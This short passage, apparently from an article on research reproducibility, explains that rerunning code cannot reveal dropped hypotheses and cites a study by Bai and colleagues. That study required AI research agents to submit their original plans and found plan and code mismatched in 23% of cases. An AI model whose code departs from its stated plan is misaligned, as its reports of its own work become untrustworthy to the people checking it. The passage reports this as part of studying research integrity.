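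Rerunning code can't reveal a hypothesis that researchers dropped before releasing anything. Bai and colleagues partly addressed this for AI-written research by requiring the agents to supply their original plans. In 23% of cases, the plan and the code didn't match. The repositories written by people often came without a plan, so the evaluators had to take the goals and methods from the finished paper, whose authors already knew the results.
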